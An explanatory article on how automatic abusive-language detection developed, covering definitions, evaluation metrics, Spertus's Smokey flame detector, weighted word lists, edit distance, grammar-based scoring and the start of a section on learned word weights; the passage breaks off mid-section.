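# How automatic detection of abusive language developed, from word lists to transformers

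## What does an abusive-language detector do, and how is it scored?

An abusive-language detector is a program that finds messages that insult, harass, threaten or otherwise attack people. It takes a message as input and returns a label or a score. "Abusive language" is an umbrella term, which *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) uses for anything meant to denigrate or offend a person or group. Websites use detectors to hide comments, to sort a human moderator's queue, or to warn writers about what they have written. Researchers have published such programs since 1997, and the task has changed little even as the methods have gone from hand-written rules to large language models.

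A classifier is a program that assigns a message to a class, such as abusive or clean. Many classifiers compute a score first. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a comment for toxicity and, separately, for insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. (The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) A site that uses such scores has to pick a threshold, say 0.8, and act on every comment above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments.

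### Insult, profanity, harassment, hate speech and toxicity

These categories overlap, and studies draw the lines between them in different places. An insult degrades an individual. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" and classes it as offensive rather than hateful. Profanity is swearing, which may not attack anyone. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021), which describes a competition for detectors, puts it in a separate class. Harassment usually means repeated conduct. Yin and colleagues (2009) defined it as "systematic efforts by a user to belittle the contributions of other users", which a single message may not be enough to show. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or gender. Toxicity concerns a comment's effect on a conversation. Perspective API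 defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it may well drive someone out of the discussion.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) classifies all hate speech as offensive language, but offensive language as hate speech only when the attack is based on traits that the speaker ascribes to a group. Definitions differ on which traits count.

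Whether a detector is right to flag a sentence as hate speech can depend on the definition used. Mandl and colleagues give "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech, because their list of group traits includes social status. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of test sentences for hate speech detectors, restricts the term to protected groups. It lists age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but not poverty. Under that definition the sentence is abusive but not hateful, like "Artists are parasites to our society", which the suite includes and labels "non-hateful".

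Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, report that some messages labelled as hate speech in one Twitter dataset are only derogatory or offensive by the standards of two other studies. They suggest classifying abuse instead by whether it targets a particular person or a whole group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse often contains telltale words. Implicit abuse that lacks them, like a sarcastic compliment on someone's intelligence, is harder for both annotators and programs to detect.

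Two scores for "hate speech detection" may describe different tasks, because definitions vary between datasets and readers cannot always look up which one applies. Of the 135 hate speech datasets in the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 41 had their own definition, 71 used an earlier one and 23 gave none.

### Training sets and test sets

Most detectors learn from labelled data, meaning messages that human annotators have assigned to a class. Usually several people read each message, and a majority vote or an extra reader settles disagreements. Developers then split the messages into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set of unseen messages, which they use to score it. For English, Mandl and colleagues provided 3,843 tweets for training and 1,281 for testing. The split matters because a program that had merely memorised its training messages would score perfectly on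 them but might fail on all others.

With a small dataset, a detector's score can depend on which messages happen to fall in the test set. Cross-validation reduces this effect. Developers split the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. They then average the ten scores. If they also want to compare settings, such as different thresholds, they need a separate validation set, because choosing the setting that scores best on the test set inflates the result. These procedures normally test on messages from the same source as the training data, so a good score does not guarantee similar performance on other platforms or in later years.

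### From four counts to a score

Comparing a detector's output with the labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are abusive messages that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are abusive messages that it misses. False positives (FP) are clean messages that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are clean messages that it leaves alone. The standard measures follow from these:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all messages that the detector gets right
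- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged messages that are abusive
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of abusive messages that the detector flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = the plain average of F1 over all classes, here abusive and clean
- AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen abusive message scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half

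Suppose 600 of a site's 10,000 comments (6%) are abusive. A detector finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,400 clean ones. That makes 480 true positives, 120 false negatives, 470 false positives and 8,930 true negatives. Precision is 480/950, or 51%, so almost half of the flagged comments are clean. F1 is 960/1,550, or 0.62. The clean class has an F1 of 0.97, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.79.

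The detector's accuracy is 94.1%. A program that never flags anything reaches 94.0% because it gets all the clean comments right, but it finds none of the abusive comments, while the detector finds 480. This is the problem of class imbalance. When one class is rare, missing every example of it barely lowers accuracy.

Other averages can also hide poor results on the rare class. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), the best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on the small hate speech class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) criticises earlier studies for reporting mainly micro-averages, which pool all messages before computing the score and so mostly reflect the largest class. Many studies prefer macro-F1 because it gives each class equal weight. However, two different formulas are called macro-F1. Some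 researchers average the classes' F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example, the second formula gives 0.81 instead of 0.79. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

AUC is calculated from scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two abusive comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The abusive comment has the higher score in five of the six possible abusive-clean pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it suits models that different sites run at different thresholds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) gives this as an advantage of threshold-free measures.

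### Why F1 changes when the detector does not

Recall depends only on the abusive messages. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of clean messages that the detector flags, depends only on the clean ones. Precision mixes the two groups, and F1 contains precision. Write R for recall, f for the false-positive rate and r for the number of clean messages per abusive one. Then

precision = R / (R + r × f)

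F1 = 2R / (1 + R + r × f)

If abuse becomes rarer, r grows, and both measures fall even though R and f stay put. For the detector in the example, with R = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| Share of abusive comments | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.61 | 94.9% |
| 6% | 51% | 0.62 | 0.79 | 94.1% |
| 30% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 87.5% |

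F1 more than triples from the top row to the bottom one, while accuracy goes down.

Published datasets span about this range. In the overview by Mishra and colleagues, 0.87% of the posts from the gaming site Kongregate are harassment, whereas about four fifths of the tweets in the 2017 dataset just mentioned are hateful or offensive, because its makers searched for tweets containing abusive words.

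Hate speech is much rarer in live traffic. Tonneau and colleagues found that it made up 0.7% on average of random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. At that share, the example detector's precision would be about 10%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision and F1 come out too high when the test set contains a larger share of positive cases than the detector will meet in use.

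This problem has partial remedies. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro-recall, the plain average of recall over the classes, does not change with the class shares. AUC does not either. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recomputing precision and F1 for one agreed share, so that results from different datasets refer to the same mix. But a measure that ignores the mix doesn't show a moderator what share of alarms will be false. The example detector has the same AUC in every row of the table, yet six of every seven alarms in the top row are false. No correction can help when the two datasets use different definitions of "hate speech".

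### What annotator agreement says about a score

All these measures treat the labels as the truth, yet annotators often disagree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading for the same reason as accuracy: two people who both call nearly everything clean will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which two annotators actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for larger groups of annotators.

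Suppose two annotators each flag 600 of the 10,000 comments and agree on 94% of all comments. Chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, so kappa is only 0.47. Both annotators flag only 300 of the same comments. If one annotator's labels were scored against the other's, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.50, and that F1 is lower than the 0.62 of the program above. With labels like these, an F1 of 0.62 could be a poor result or about as good as can be expected.

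Reported agreement between annotators varies widely. Waseem and colleagues put kappa at roughly 0.60 to 0.80 in studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech. Röttger and colleagues reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, but on sentences they had written to be clear-cut. Agreement within one project is also a poor guide to agreement between projects. Mishra and colleagues describe a Twitter dataset with a kappa of 0.84 among its annotators. A later dataset shares 2,876 of its tweets, and kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.14.

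Agreement between annotators may limit how high a detector can score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesizes that it roughly does, for labels of positive and negative sentiment. The limit is not strict, because test labels are usually majority votes and a program can predict the vote better than a single annotator would, although it is then predicting only the vote.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much disagreement among annotators lowers a classifier's score. They used 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, each rated for toxicity by four to ten or so people. Some annotators had rated the same comment more than once, so the researchers could estimate how often people contradict themselves and remove that noise. They then compared predictions with the remaining stable opinions of individual annotators. A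 hypothetical perfect classifier that reproduces every majority label fell from an AUC of 1.0 to 0.73. A real neural network fell from 0.973 to 0.726, which is close to the best possible AUC, but its precision of 0.51 was well below the perfect classifier's 0.77.

Classifiers also make more errors on messages that annotators disagree about. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the unanimous test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Annotators who split between "hateful" and "offensive" seem to have read the same evidence but drawn the line in different places. They had also marked the words behind their decisions, and in 58%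 of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped by half or more. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain most of these disputes, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

### The sequence of methods

The main approaches appeared in roughly this order. The dates up to 2015 follow Mishra and colleagues.

- 1997: hand-written rules, in Ellen Spertus's program Smokey, which looked for "flames", the word at the time for abusive online messages.
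- 2009: support vector machines, which learn from labelled messages how much weight to give each word.
- 2010: weighted lexicons, meaning lists of abusive words and phrases with a number for the severity of each.
- 2015: paragraph embeddings, which represent a whole comment as a list of numbers, so that comments with similar wording lie close together.
- Around 2017: convolutional networks, which slide learned pattern detectors along the text, and recurrent networks, which read it in order and carry a memory forward.
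- From 2019: transformers, networks that interpret each word in the light of the others and that learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they see any labelled abuse.
- From 2023: large language models that receive a written instruction, often with a definition of hate speech, and no labelled examples. Further training on such instructions is a more recent variant, as in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026).

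Older methods stayed in use for some time after new ones appeared. Mandl and colleagues used a support vector machine to find likely hateful tweets for their 2021 competition, in which most of the best entries were transformers.

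## How did the first detectors use hand-written rules and word lists?

Smokey, the first published detector, checked the grammar of a sentence as well as its words. Ellen Spertus wrote the program at Microsoft Research to recognise flames in email. A simpler search for obscene words would have missed most flames, because only 12% of those she had collected contained vulgar words (Spertus, 1997). More than a third of the vulgar messages were not flames. Word lists nevertheless became the usual tool on websites, and later researchers added weights, spelling checks and grammar to them.

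### Messages to three political websites

To collect flames, Spertus asked the webmasters of controversial pages for messages that visitors had sent through feedback forms. The pages were NewtWatch, which criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich; the Right Side of the Web, a conservative site; and the site of Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting, a media watch group best known for disputing the claims of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh. She chose private messages because people who flame in public tend to be cleverer and more indirect. This probably made her task easier than that of later studies, most of which use public comments.

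Four Microsoft employees, two men and two women, rated each of the 1,222 messages as "flame", "okay" or "maybe". They were told to look for insulting or abusive language, but to ignore mere disagreement and insults to anyone whom both the sender and the recipient disliked. For example, one visitor sent NewtWatch an obscene remark about Gingrich, which was friendly there but would have been a flame at The Right Side of the Web. Nobody rated messages from more than one site, because the raters had to keep the recipient's politics in mind.

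All four raters agreed on 80% of the messages. Spertus counted a message as a flame if at least three raters called it one, which was true of 7.5% of messages. A message counted as okay if at least three raters called it okay and none called it a flame, which was true of 80%. Spertus labeled the rest "maybe".

### 47 features

Smokey first ran each sentence through a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. Hand-written rules then checked the sentence for 47 features. Each rule returned 1 or 0, except for one that counted exclamation points. Smokey added up the results for each feature across all the sentences in a message, which turned the message into a list of 47 numbers.

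Many of the rules match common ways people insult each other, such as "you" followed by a noun phrase ("you bozos"), commands ("Get used to it!") and condescending phrases ("your so-called"). Some match a negative word close to "you" or to the name of the website. Others match signs of friendliness, including thanks, requests, praise, smiley faces and offers to link to the page.

A few rules depended on the site. Each site had a list of "villains", which for NewtWatch included Gingrich and Limbaugh. An obscene word in the same sentence as a villain counted as a separate feature. Spertus also listed web browsers as villains, so that swearing about a browser wouldn't be mistaken for swearing at the webmaster.

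The table gives some of the features Spertus lists, with the percentages of matching sentences that came from flames and from okay messages. The rest came from "maybe" messages.

| Feature | Matching sentences | In flames | In okay messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative word near "you" | 19 | 74% | 16% |
| Obscene word, no villain | 17 | 59% | 29% |
| Obscene word and a villain | 4 | 0% | 100% |
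| "You" plus a noun phrase (except "guys" and "folks") | 30 | 53% | 33% |
| "You guys" | 38 | 21% | 66% |
| Insulting phrase specific to the site | 49 | 43% | 29% |
| Epithet, such as "get a life" | 33 | 39% | 21% |
| Short command | 159 | 14% | 69% |
| Exclamation points | 460 | 9% | 81% |
| "Thanks" | 266 | 2% | 92% |
| Command with "keep up" | 112 | 1% | 97% |
| *All messages* | | 7% | 83% |

Short commands were a weak sign of hostility, partly because the parser made errors such as reading "Cool page" as an instruction to cool a page. The strongest features are rare, and the 74% in the top row represents only 14 sentences. The figures for epithets also conflict with the article's text, in which Spertus writes that no non-flame contained an epithet.

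### How a decision tree chooses its questions

Spertus used C4.5, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds a decision tree from labelled examples, instead of deciding by hand how to combine the features. A decision tree tests one feature of a message at a time, such as whether it contains an epithet. The result determines the next test or, at the end of a path, the message's class.

To choose a question, C4.5 measures how well it separates the classes. The usual measure of how mixed a group of messages is, called entropy, is

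H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the share of each class in the group. H is 0 if all the messages belong to one class and 1 if two classes are equally common. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their size.

Suppose 20 of 100 messages are flames, so that the entropy H is 0.72. An insult to the recipient occurs in 12 messages, 10 of which are flames. Splitting on this feature leaves an average entropy of 0.53, a gain of 0.19. Exclamation points occur in 50 messages, 12 of which are flames. Splitting on them leaves an average entropy of 0.71, a gain of less than 0.01, so the insult is the better feature to split on.

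C4.5 then divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes. Without this correction, the gain would overstate the value of a question that splits the messages into many tiny groups. For features that are counts, the program tries different cut-offs, such as more than two exclamation points. It repeats the search within each group, then prunes branches that seem unlikely to hold for new messages. It can also rewrite the finished tree as a list of if-then rules, the form Spertus published.

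Such programs do badly when the classes are imbalanced, and the 720 training messages included 574 okay messages but only 58 flames. Spertus therefore removed obviously friendly messages first. Smokey immediately classified a message as okay if it had any of ten features that almost always meant "okay". One of these features was the phrase "Keep up the good work", because only 1 of the 70 training messages containing it was a flame.

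This step removed 359 okay messages and 28 "maybe" messages and cut the ratio of okay messages to flames from about 10:1 to 4.5:1. It also removed 10 of the 58 flames. No later step could recover them, so Smokey could find at most 83% of the flames in its own training set.

### A message's path through the rules

After the removal step, the published rules classify a message as a flame if it meets any of these conditions:

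- an insult to the recipient, and at most one short command
- an obscene word without a villain, and no short command
- an insult specific to the site, at least one short command, and no phrase from the middle of three grades of condescension
- an insult specific to the site, and "you guys"
- an epithet, and a negative word that is not near "you", the site's name or a villain

Otherwise, the message is okay if it has no site-specific insult, epithet or "you" plus noun phrase. It must also have either no short command or no insult to a villain and at most two exclamation points. Messages that fit neither description are apparently labelled "maybe". Spertus counted "maybe" as "flame" when she scored the program, to offset the tree's bias towards the common class.

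The message "I looked at your page. You are an idiot." has none of the ten friendly features, so Smokey applies its rules. "Idiot" is on its list of bad nouns and appears near "you", so it counts as an insult to the recipient. The message contains no short commands. It meets the first condition, so Smokey classifies it as a flame. If the sender adds "Keep up the good work", the removal step classifies the message as okay and the rules are never applied.

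Messages classed as "maybe" also counted as flames. One real message told a webmaster to get a life and stop using Limbaugh "as your way to stardom". If the epithet "get a life" is the only feature detected, the message meets none of the conditions for a flame, but the epithet also rules out "okay", so the message is classed as "maybe".

Some of the conditions make little sense as descriptions of insults. For example, the second condition classifies an obscene message as a flame only if it contains no short command, so adding "Go away" can change the label from flame to okay. The tree was trained on only 48 flames, so some of its conditions probably reflect chance patterns in that sample.

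### What the 64% means

Spertus tested the program on 502 further messages, which she analysed only after freezing the system. She left out 42 on which the raters disagreed. The remaining 460 came out as follows:

| Smokey's verdict | Rated okay | Rated flame |
|---|---|---|
| Okay | 422 | 10 |
| Maybe | 6 | 8 |
| Flame | 4 | 10 |

Smokey correctly classified 98% of the okay messages and 18 of the 28 flames (64%) when "maybe" was counted as "flame". It also flagged 10 harmless messages, so its precision was 18/28, and more than a third of the messages it flagged were harmless. Its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 93.9% for a program that never flags anything.

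The test had so few flames that the 64% is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 79%. Leaving out the disputed messages also made the test easier than real use, where a program has to classify every message. The test messages came from the same three sites as the training messages, so the result doesn't show how well Smokey would have worked on a fourth site, where someone would have had to write new lists of villains and insults.

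If only "flame" verdicts count, Smokey finds 10 flames and raises 4 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. An early press account (Garfinkel, in *Smokey*) reported a false-positive rate below 1% and about half the flames missed. That account may describe an earlier version, since it also mentions nearly a hundred rules.

Spertus also tried linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It correctly identified only 39% of the flames in the test set, along with 97% of the okay messages. It had been very accurate on some of the first 720 messages, which she had held back from the regression. She thinks the earlier result was better because she had tuned the features on all 720 messages, adding insulting adjectives by hand whenever Smokey failed to recognise them. The held-back messages were therefore not really new to the program.

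This explains why regression did worse on the final test than on the held-back messages, but not why the tree did better than regression, since both used the same tuned features. The two differed by seven flames, which is too few to show that trees suit the task better in general.

Smokey missed flames for several reasons. One sender put spaces between the letters of "GET OVER IT", another wrote "Keep up your efforts" sarcastically, and a third insulted people who "hide behind pseudonyms" without saying that the recipient was one of them. Spertus expected an "arms race" in which flamers would learn to avoid published rules. She suggested using Smokey to sort mail, so that busy webmasters could read the friendly messages first and a false alarm would only delay a message.

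Researchers kept writing rules by hand for another decade. Mahmud, Ahmed and Khan (2008), in *Detecting flames and insults in text*, treated insults as an extreme form of subjective language and wrote rules to distinguish them from information.

### Plain and weighted word lists

Most websites used a much simpler method. They split a message into words, compared each with a list, and flagged the message if any word matched. Many programs also apply a stemmer, which cuts off endings so that "losers" matches "loser". In 2012, Chen, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Detecting Offensive Language in Social Media to Protect Adolescent Online Safety* that most popular social networks relied on word lists. YouTube had a fixed one, and Facebook let page owners write their own.

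A plain word list treats mild and vicious insults alike. In *Flaming*, David Kaufer (2000), a professor of English at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a dictionary that separated stronger phrases from weaker ones. He studied some 1,200 messages from alt.flame, a newsgroup where people insulted one another for sport, and collected about 3,000 phrases. One strong phrase was enough to flag a message, while weaker phrases counted only if they made up a certain percentage of the text. He noted that such percentages are unreliable in very short and very long messages.

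The email program Eudora had a feature called MoodWatch that was based partly on this work. It scanned incoming and outgoing mail for listed words and phrases and marked messages with one to three chili peppers, according to Salon's *How stupid can an e-mail program be?* (2000). Writers at the magazine Cabinet tested it with their own sentences. "The doctor examined his tongue" received three peppers, while a message that began "You're a terrible liar and a cheat" received none.

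In *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification* (2010), Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues combined a weighted list of about 2,700 words and phrases with classifiers that learn from labelled messages. They gave each entry a weight from 1 to 5 and adjusted the weights on training data. An entry could include a gap, written as "Somebody", that matched up to three words of any kind. Entries also covered different verb and noun endings.

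Their program worked in three steps. The first chose about 1,700 of 15,636 possible features, most of them words, that best separated flames from other messages. The second used these features to estimate the probability that a message was a flame. The third combined this estimate with the number of list matches at each weight, the highest weight and the average weight.

The dataset contained 1,525 messages, 32% of which were flames. Most of the messages came from Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, and 372 were sentences that users had typed into a company's interactive service. In ten-fold cross-validation, accuracy was 84.3% after the first step, 90.8% after the second and 96.8% after the third. The final program found 454 of the 487 flames and wrongly flagged 16 other messages.

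These results are probably too high, because Razavi and colleagues chose the 1,700 features using the whole dataset, including the messages used to test the program in each round of cross-validation. Spertus's regression was affected by the same kind of mistake. Razavi and colleagues noticed the problem and also tested the program on randomly chosen messages that had played no part in choosing the features. The full program found 32 of the 36 flames in this set, with no false alarms among 86 okay messages. This detection rate of 89% is good, but with only 36 flames, the uncertainty interval is roughly 75% to 96%.

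The list's own contribution is harder to judge because the third step added both the list and a new kind of classifier. Accuracy rose by six percentage points, but Razavi and colleagues did not report how much either addition would have helped without the other. Their scores also don't establish that the program was better than Smokey, because flames made up about a third of their messages but only 6% of Spertus's test set.

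### Misspellings and edit distance

People often disguise listed words by changing a letter or two. A list can't include every variant, but a program can check whether a word is close to a listed one. The most common measure is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into the other. For example, "1diot" is one edit away from "idiot", and "stuupid" is one edit away from "stupid".

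A program works this out by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one word and the first j characters of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The table starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last cell holds the distance between the full words.

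In 2012, Sood, Antin and Churchill's *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* extended a word list by using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. Their program flagged a word if the number of punctuation marks in it equalled its distance from a listed word, or if that distance was below a limit that depended on the word's length. For example, "st*p!d" would count as "stupid" because it contains two punctuation marks and is two changes away.

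Many harmless words are also close to listed ones. "Loser" is one step from both "closer" and "lower", and an early version of the program flagged "shirt" and the name "Mike". Sood and colleagues therefore excluded all words in an English dictionary or a list of first names. This removes such false alarms but lets through any disguise that happens to be an ordinary word or a name.

Researchers tested several word lists on 6,354 comments from a social news site. At least three paid online workers had checked each comment for profanity, including disguised profanity, and 9.4% of the comments contained some.

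| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List shared among forum hosts | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Larger list written by web users | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Larger list with stemming | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Larger list with edit distance | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The larger list found almost twice as many of the profane comments as the smaller one. Stemming and edit distance added little, and even the best version missed more than half. Although that version searched only for swear words, the workers judged almost half the comments it flagged not to be profane. The workers and the people who wrote the lists seem to have had different ideas of profanity.

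A support vector machine trained on the same comments had a precision of 0.84 at the same recall of 0.42. None of these scores measures the detection of abuse, because the comments counted as profane included friendly ones with a swear word and left out insults without one.

### Combining a list with grammar

Word lists also ignore who or what a word refers to. "This game is stupid" and "You are stupid" contain the same listed word, but only the second attacks a person. Chen and colleagues combined two lists with a parser to tell such sentences apart. They had 359 strongly offensive words, worth 1 point each, and 251 weakly offensive words, worth 0.5. If the parser found a grammatical link between a listed word and a person, such as "you" or a screen name, the program doubled the word's value. A link to another listed word multiplied it by 1.5. In symbols, a sentence's score is

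O = Σ (value of word × multiplier)

and a score of 1 or more makes it offensive. If "stupid" is a weak word, "This game is stupid" scores 0.5 and passes, while "You are stupid" scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and does not. Two linked weak words score 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. Chen and colleagues give this as the main cause of false alarms: "fake and stupid" counted as offensive even when it described a video.

The detector had a reported precision of 98.2% and recall of 94.3% on 1,700 sentences from YouTube comments, 173 of which its developers had labelled offensive. These figures are weak evidence of agreement with human judgment, because the labels and the scoring rule used the same definition. A sentence was offensive if it contained a strongly offensive word, or a weakly offensive one that described another user. The test mostly shows that the parser and word lists applied this definition correctly.

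The comparison with simpler methods was also uneven. The word matcher, which found 66% of the offensive sentences, flagged a sentence only if it contained both a listed word and a reference to a person. But under the definition, a strong word alone makes a sentence offensive, so a matcher that looked just for strong words would have caught many of the sentences this one missed.

Another of their experiments used more independent labels. Three volunteers read the posts of YouTube users and judged whether each user was offensive, and only unanimous judgments counted. When users had written strongly offensive words, counts of listed words predicted the judgments better than the grammar-based scores did. When none of the posts contained such words, the grammar-based scores did better, and combined with features of the users' writing style they reached a precision and recall of about 78%. Grammar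 seems to help most with weakly offensive words, whose effect depends on their target.

Chen and colleagues use "you are such a crying baby" as an example of an insult that word lists miss. Their own program also relies on a list, so it would give the insult a score of 0 unless the list included one of those words.

Other systems used grammar to decide what to delete. YouTube's filter replaced listed words with asterisks, but readers could easily guess them. *Filtering Offensive Language in Online Communities using Grammatical Relations* (Xu and Zhu, 2010) describes a program meant to remove the whole insult and leave the rest of the comment readable. The program reduces "it is aston martin and you are a crying pig" to "it is aston martin". In 2,063 sentences with listed words, it removed the same words as human editors in 91%, too many in 6% and too few in 3%. These figures measure editing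 rather than detection, since any sentence without a listed word counted as clean.

### Words that gain abusive senses

Word lists become outdated because people invent new insults and ordinary words acquire abusive meanings. "Snowflake", for example, is now also an insult for someone who seems too easily offended. A list of single words treats every occurrence of a word the same way, so a program flags weather reports if "snowflake" is on its list and misses the insult if it isn't.

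Longer phrases flag fewer innocent messages, but they also match fewer messages overall. Kaufer advised against listing "screw" by itself as strong evidence and preferred "screw you", which is rarely innocent. He also described a case that no list of phrases could settle. A supervisor who knows that an employee feels bad about a late report asks, "When is the report coming out?" The employee may experience this as a flame, but in most other offices it is an ordinary question.

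Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched for English words that have gained an abusive sense and kept an innocent one. They merged nine lexicons into 21,263 entries, then dropped plurals, very short words and words without a suitable entry in the online dictionary Wiktionary, which left 6,696. Of these, 2,503 had both a neutral sense and one that Wiktionary marks as derogatory or offensive, and were neither very rare nor very common in two large text collections. They then gave a small language model the definitions without the words, and it classified 522 of the words as having both kinds of sense.

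To find words whose meaning had changed, the researchers gave the 522 words to two of Google's Gemini models. Each model judged them twice, first in the role of a linguist from the early 20th century and then in that of a present-day specialist in online abuse. Words judged offensive in only one of the two periods became candidates. After a check by hand, 19 remained, including "snowflake", "tart", "swine", "shill" and the name "Karen".

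For someone running a word filter, the earlier counts matter more than the final 19. Between 8% and 37% of the 6,696 listed words also have an innocent sense, depending on whether one relies on the language model or the dictionary's labels, so matching many of the listed words without context risks false alarms. The counts don't show how often these occur, because Franzese and colleagues did not run a filter on real messages. In a related result from the 2017 Twitter dataset mentioned earlier, annotators judged about three quarters of the tweets gathered by keyword to be offensive but not hateful.

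The choice of the 19 words is less certain. Two runs of the same Gemini model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of the two different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs per model and kept the words that both models had produced. As a check, they looked for five words they already knew had changed, and all five were among those kept. However, the instructions for the historical role had named one of them, "snowflake", as an example of an inoffensive word.

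All 19 words went from neutral to abusive. This probably reflects the sources, as Franzese and colleagues acknowledge. Their texts from before 1965 are newspapers, which seldom printed insults, while most of their recent texts come from extremist forums. The study therefore can't show how often words lose an abusive sense, for example when the people they once targeted reclaim them.

Classifiers that learn from labelled messages also get worse as language changes, but their developers can retrain them on newer messages. The owner of a word list has to notice each new insult and add it by hand.

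### Where lists are still useful

Checking a sentence against a word list is fast. Chen and colleagues estimated that looking up the words of a sentence took about 0.07 milliseconds, compared with more than 10 for their full analysis. Their program therefore parsed only the sentences that contained a listed word. They expected this to reduce the average time to 2.6 milliseconds on YouTube, where over 80% of the content contained no listed words. However, an abusive sentence with no listed words would never receive the full analysis.

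A word list can also catch messages that a learned classifier misses. In the study by Sood and colleagues, the support vector machine and the larger list with edit distance each found 42% of the profane comments. Together they found 64%, because each caught some that the other missed. Flagging every comment that either method found raised F1 to 0.63, from 0.56 for the support vector machine alone. Flagging only the comments that both methods found gave a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.20. A site might use the first combination to select comments for a moderator and the second to delete comments automatically.

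Finally, a list needs no training data, and its decisions are easy to explain and correct. A moderator can see which word triggered an alarm and remove it from the list. Lists can also be used to test other detectors. Franzese and colleagues suggest that developers use their 19 words this way, by giving a detector harmless sentences about snow or pastry and counting how many it flags.

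## What changed when classifiers learned word weights from labelled messages?

From 2009, researchers had programs calculate a weight for every word in a set of labelled messages, including words that nobody would think of as abusive. In a weighted lexicon, a person chooses the entries and gives each one a weight. Spertus's decision tree had also learned from labelled messages, but it could only combine the 47 features she had written by hand.

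### Turning a message into numbers

The program first turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers with one position for every word in the training messages. In the simplest version, each number is how many times that word appears in the message. Most of the numbers are 0, because a message contains only a few of the many thousands of words. Researchers call this a bag of words because it keeps the words but loses their order, so "You are stupid" and "Are you stupid?" have the same vector.

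Plain counts treat "the" and "stupid" alike. A common alternative, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that few messages contain:

TF-IDF = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the message, N is the number of messages in the collection, and df is the number of messages that contain the word. Suppose that "you" occurs in 4,000 of 10,000 messages and "stupid" in 100. In the message "You are stupid", "you" gets 1 × log₁₀(2.5), or 0.40, and "stupid" gets 1 × log₁₀(100), or 2. A word that occurs in every message gets 0. The exact formula varies between programs, and many also rescale each message's vector so that long messages don't get larger numbers than short ones.

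TF-IDF does not use the labels. "Thermostat" is rarer than "stupid" on most sites, so it would get a higher value. The classifier learns a second set of numbers that determine whether each word counts for or against abuse.

### How a linear classifier learns its weights

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

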